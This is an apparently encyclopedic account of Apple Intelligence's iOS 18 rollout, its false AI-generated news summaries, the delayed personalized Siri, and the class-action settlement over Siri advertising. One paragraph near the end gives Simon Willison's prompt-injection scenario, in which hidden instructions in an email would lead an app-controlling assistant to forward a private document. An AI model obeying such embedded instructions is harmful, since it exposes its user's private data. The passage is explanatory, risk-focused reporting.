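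Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple had already discussed such a system with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One reason he gave for the delay was that the system would not fit with Apple's campaign against the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for large technology platforms. Presumably Apple would find it harder to argue against opening up its software in Europe after opening up Siri by choice. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but as of September 2026 the European Commission had not designated any. European broadcasters had asked it in March to start doing so, and named Siri as one example.

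## The releases from iOS 18.1 to 18.4 and the missing Siri features

Apple released iOS 18 on 16 September 2024 without any Apple Intelligence features and added them in updates over the next six and a half months. The dates and features in this table come from Apple's notices, starting with *iOS 18 is available today, making iPhone more personal and capable* (2024). The iOS 18.3 entries come from Apple's release notes, which MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025) reproduces.

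| Version | Date | Apple Intelligence features | Languages and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.0 | 16 September 2024 | None | None |
| iOS 18.1 | 28 October 2024 | Writing Tools, Siri's new look and typing, Clean Up, Photos search, summaries of mail and notifications, Smart Reply, Reduce Interruptions | U.S. English, in most regions |
| iOS 18.2 | 11 December 2024 | Image Playground, Genmoji, Image Wand, the ChatGPT link, visual intelligence, changes the user describes in words | English for Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and the U.K.; in the EU, on Macs only |
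| iOS 18.3 | 27 January 2025 | More uses for visual intelligence; news and entertainment summaries suspended | None added |
| iOS 18.4 | 31 March 2025 | Priority Notifications, a Sketch style in Image Playground | French, German, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean, simplified Chinese, and English for India and Singapore; iPhones and iPads in the EU |

The iPhone 16 went on sale in September, so its first buyers waited more than five weeks for features Apple was already using to sell it. Apple's September notice made the delay less clear by listing "the introduction of Apple Intelligence" among the things iOS 18 offered that day, though it then explained that the features would start the following month.

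### Staging by device, language and region

Some features reached certain devices first. Visual intelligence identifies what the user points the camera at, and can send the picture to Google or ChatGPT. At first it worked only on the iPhone 16, where users opened it with a new button called Camera Control. The iPhone 15 Pro got it in iOS 18.4 through a different button, so the older phone had evidently been able to run it. Genmoji came to iPhones and iPads before Macs.

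When Apple (2024) announced iOS 18.1 in October, people in most regions could use the Apple Intelligence features if they set both their device and Siri to U.S. English. Someone in London could therefore use Writing Tools in October, but had to wait until December to use them with British English. iOS 18.4 added Simplified Chinese, although Apple did not launch the features in mainland China with that update.

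Apple held the features back from iPhones and iPads in the European Union until iOS 18.4. In June 2024 it had blamed the Digital Markets Act, arguing that having to open parts of its systems to competitors could force it to weaken privacy and security. Mac owners in the EU could use the features months earlier, which fits Apple's explanation because the European Commission had applied the Act to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS. It is less clear what changed by the spring, because Apple did not say how it had resolved its concerns when it promised the EU release in December (Apple, 2024) or when it announced it in March (Apple, 2025).

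### Reviews of the released features

The picture tools got a better reception than the notification summaries. In 2025, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* said Image Playground's guardrails were successful and called the news summaries the most controversial AI feature Apple had ever shipped.

Android Authority, a site that covers Apple's main competitor in phone software, raised the more basic objection that iPhones had long been bad at managing notifications and that the summaries were a futile attempt to make up for this. Android has notification channels, which let a user turn off one kind of alert from an app and keep the rest. The complaint seems fair, because a summary shortens an unwanted alert but the user still has to look at it. Reduce Interruptions does hold some alerts back, but the phone selects them automatically.

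### The false news summaries

On 21 November 2024, an iPhone combined three New York Times alerts into one notification, part of which read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica drew attention to the mistake on social media with a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

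Three weeks later, within days of the feature's launch in Britain, a summary of BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the other two items in the notification, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy, told the BBC he was surprised that Apple had put its name on a "demonstrably half-baked product". Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, called on Apple to withdraw news summaries.

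BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors, both from 3 January 2025. One summary stated that Littler had won the world championship, when he had won his semi-final but not yet played the final. The other, in the BBC Sport app, falsely described Rafael Nadal as a Brazilian who had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

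Apple did not respond to the BBC's December complaint until January. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple promises software update to address Apple Intelligence notification summary complaints*, Apple replied that the features were "in beta" and that an update in the coming weeks would make it clearer when text was a summary. The beta label was a weak defense for features Apple had released to the public and was advertising. Critics also pointed out that clearer labeling would leave the false headlines on people's screens.

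BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Apple had turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3 after another bad summary, this time of Washington Post alerts. The public release on 27 January extended this to all users. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics.

### How a shorter headline becomes false

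A headline is already a summary, so it has few words to spare. The phone was trying to reduce several of them to a few words each, and this can go wrong in more than one way:

- A qualifier disappears. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives the example of an anti-vaccine lawyer who became a "vaccine lawyer". Losing one prefix reversed what the story was about.
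- A stage disappears. A warrant became an arrest, and a place in the final became a title. In both cases the summary reported something that might happen next as if it had already happened.
- Details get attached to the wrong person, as with Nadal.

The Mangione error is harder to explain by omission, because no accurate headline said that he had shot himself. The model probably connected his name with a shooting in the wrong way. This can happen because language models generate likely wording, which may be false.

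Readers had little chance of noticing the false items, which appeared next to accurate ones under the name of a publisher they trusted, with only a small icon to indicate that AI had written them. BBC News pointed out that most people's summaries were probably unique, since each phone combines whatever alerts it has received. Publishers therefore could not easily check the summaries and depended on readers to send in screenshots. Apple had not said how many error reports it had received, and its published safety tests had not measured how often ordinary summaries were false.

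Reporters Without Borders wanted news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute said that, apart from human oversight, companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never make things up. In practice, the group's condition would therefore have ruled out automatic news summaries.

MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported in July that users could turn news summaries back on in the test version, with italics and a label naming Apple Intelligence. Apple said it had improved the summaries, but according to AppleInsider, the settings screen carried a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described the new summaries as ranging from funny to confusing. Apple kept the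 feature in the final release of iOS 26. The warning is honest, but checking the information, as it advises, means opening the story, so the summary saves the reader no time.

### What Siri could do by iOS 18.4

By the end of March 2025, Apple had released most of the Siri changes it had announced, but not personalized Siri:

| Announced in June 2024 | Status in iOS 18.4 |
|---|---|
| New look, typing to Siri | Released in iOS 18.1 |
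| Following corrections and recent requests | Released in iOS 18.1 |
| Answering questions about Apple devices | Released in iOS 18.1 |
| Passing questions to ChatGPT | Released in iOS 18.2 |
| Understanding the screen | Missing |
| Acting within and across apps | Missing |
| Using personal context | Missing |

Siri's conversational abilities improved modestly. Apple's *iOS 18 All New Features* (2024) gives the example of asking when the Warriors play next and then saying "Add that to my calendar". This only requires Siri to remember the previous request, which is much easier than searching the user's mail for their mother's flight.

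In its October and December notices, Apple again promised the missing abilities for "the months to come". An October photo caption again described them in the present tense: "Siri can draw on a user's personal context to answer questions." When iOS 18.3 came out on 27 January, MacRumors still expected the next update to contain new Siri features.

### The delay and Apple's explanation

On 7 March 2025, less than six weeks later, Apple announced that personalized Siri would take longer than it had thought. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.4 release notes* gave 2026 as the new date. Apple also withdrew its advertisements for the features, which had been running for several months (MacRumors, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). In one, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplied it.

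John Gruber, who had interviewed Apple's executives on stage in June 2024, wrote in March 2025 that Apple had never really demonstrated personalized Siri. Journalists at WWDC had seen other Apple Intelligence features running on real devices, but they had seen this one only in a video. Gruber called it a concept video, one that shows what a company would like to build. He blamed himself for not noticing the difference at the time.

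Apple disputed this. In interviews in June 2025, Craig Federighi said the video had shown working software. He said Apple had designed two versions of the underlying system, and the video showed the first. The company spent months trying to make that version reliable enough to release, concluded that it never would be, and moved to the second, more thorough design.

Federighi's account and Gruber's criticism can be reconciled, because software that handles a few prepared requests once, which is enough for a video, may still fail too often when millions of people use it. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that a senior Siri manager, Robby Walker, had told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Even fairly reliable software can have a success rate in that range. If a request needs three steps and each one independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole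 request succeeds only 73% of the time. Gruber's point about evidence still stands, because nobody outside Apple had been able to see how often the software failed.

The day after the announcement, Willison raised a different problem, prompt injection. Someone could send the user an email containing hidden instructions, for example to forward a private document. An assistant that can act in other apps might follow those instructions when it reads the email to look for flight details. Willison had first written about this risk to personal assistants in 2023 and thought it was no closer to being solved. Apple attributed the delay to quality, so it is unclear how much prompt injection contributed, but improving the model's accuracy would not necessarily prevent such attacks.

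In March 2025, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset. The new team needed another year and a half to finish the missing features. In January 2026, Apple announced a partnership with Google on its next models, and reports of a further delay followed in February. Tim Cook told investors in the spring that personalized Siri would come out that year.

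The missing Siri features arrived in beta with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, as part of the rebuilt assistant Apple calls Siri AI. That was about 27 months after the announcement, when Apple had promised them within a year or so. Siri AI runs on every device that supports Apple Intelligence, so people who had bought an iPhone 15 Pro or iPhone 16 for these features eventually got them. By then, competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already moved beyond chatbots to tools built around AI agents, as Scribner (2026) observed in *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95*.

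### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in California in March 2025, and the court later combined his case with several similar ones. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. They argued that its marketing had created a "clear and reasonable consumer expectation" that the advanced Siri features would come with the iPhone 16.

Apple denied wrongdoing and largely emphasized how few features were at issue. It described the claims as concerning the availability of just two features, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, though in 2024 it had presented them as three abilities. Its press releases from October 2024 to March 2025 name roughly 20 features that did arrive, depending on how one groups them. But this count gives a Sketch style in Image Playground the same weight as an assistant that can search your messages, and Apple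 had built advertisements around the assistant. Apple's better argument is that it had said from the start that some features would come later. The court never had to decide whether an ordinary buyer would have understood that from the ads.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to a $250 million settlement without admitting wrongdoing. It covers about 37 million phones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all five iPhone 16 models, but no iPads or Macs, although Apple had promised their owners the same Siri. The plaintiffs' lawyers had their own reasons to settle, and their motion, quoted in Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026), mentions the timing of the features' eventual release as one of the uncertainties of the case.

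Buyers can claim $25 per phone, and up to $95 if there are few claims. The $25 is not guaranteed, because the fund could not pay it to everyone. If the lawyers receive a quarter of the money, a share that the blogger Manton Reece, whom Tsai quotes, described as common, $187.5 million would remain. That is enough to pay $25 each for 7.5 million phones, or about a fifth of those covered. Payments would shrink if people claimed for more phones than that, and would reach $95 only if they claimed for fewer than 2 million.

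Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone because of features that hadn't shipped. But he wasn't sure what would be better, since returning the phone a year later wouldn't help much if the buyer no longer had the old one.

Five of the named plaintiffs opposed the deal because it did not distinguish between buyers whose claims were worth very different amounts. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone, and gave preliminary approval in July 2026. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also notes that payments are unlikely to reach the $95 cap.

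As of early December 2026, the court had not given final approval, and Apple's customers cannot receive any money until it does. The order set the final hearing for 29 September 2027, but the court later brought the schedule forward, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*. The hearing is now due on 24 February 2027. Claims are open until 21 December 2026, and claimants must confirm that they expected the missing Siri features when they bought the phone. Top Class Actions noted that the settlement does not cover shareholder lawsuits accusing Apple of misleading investors about Siri.
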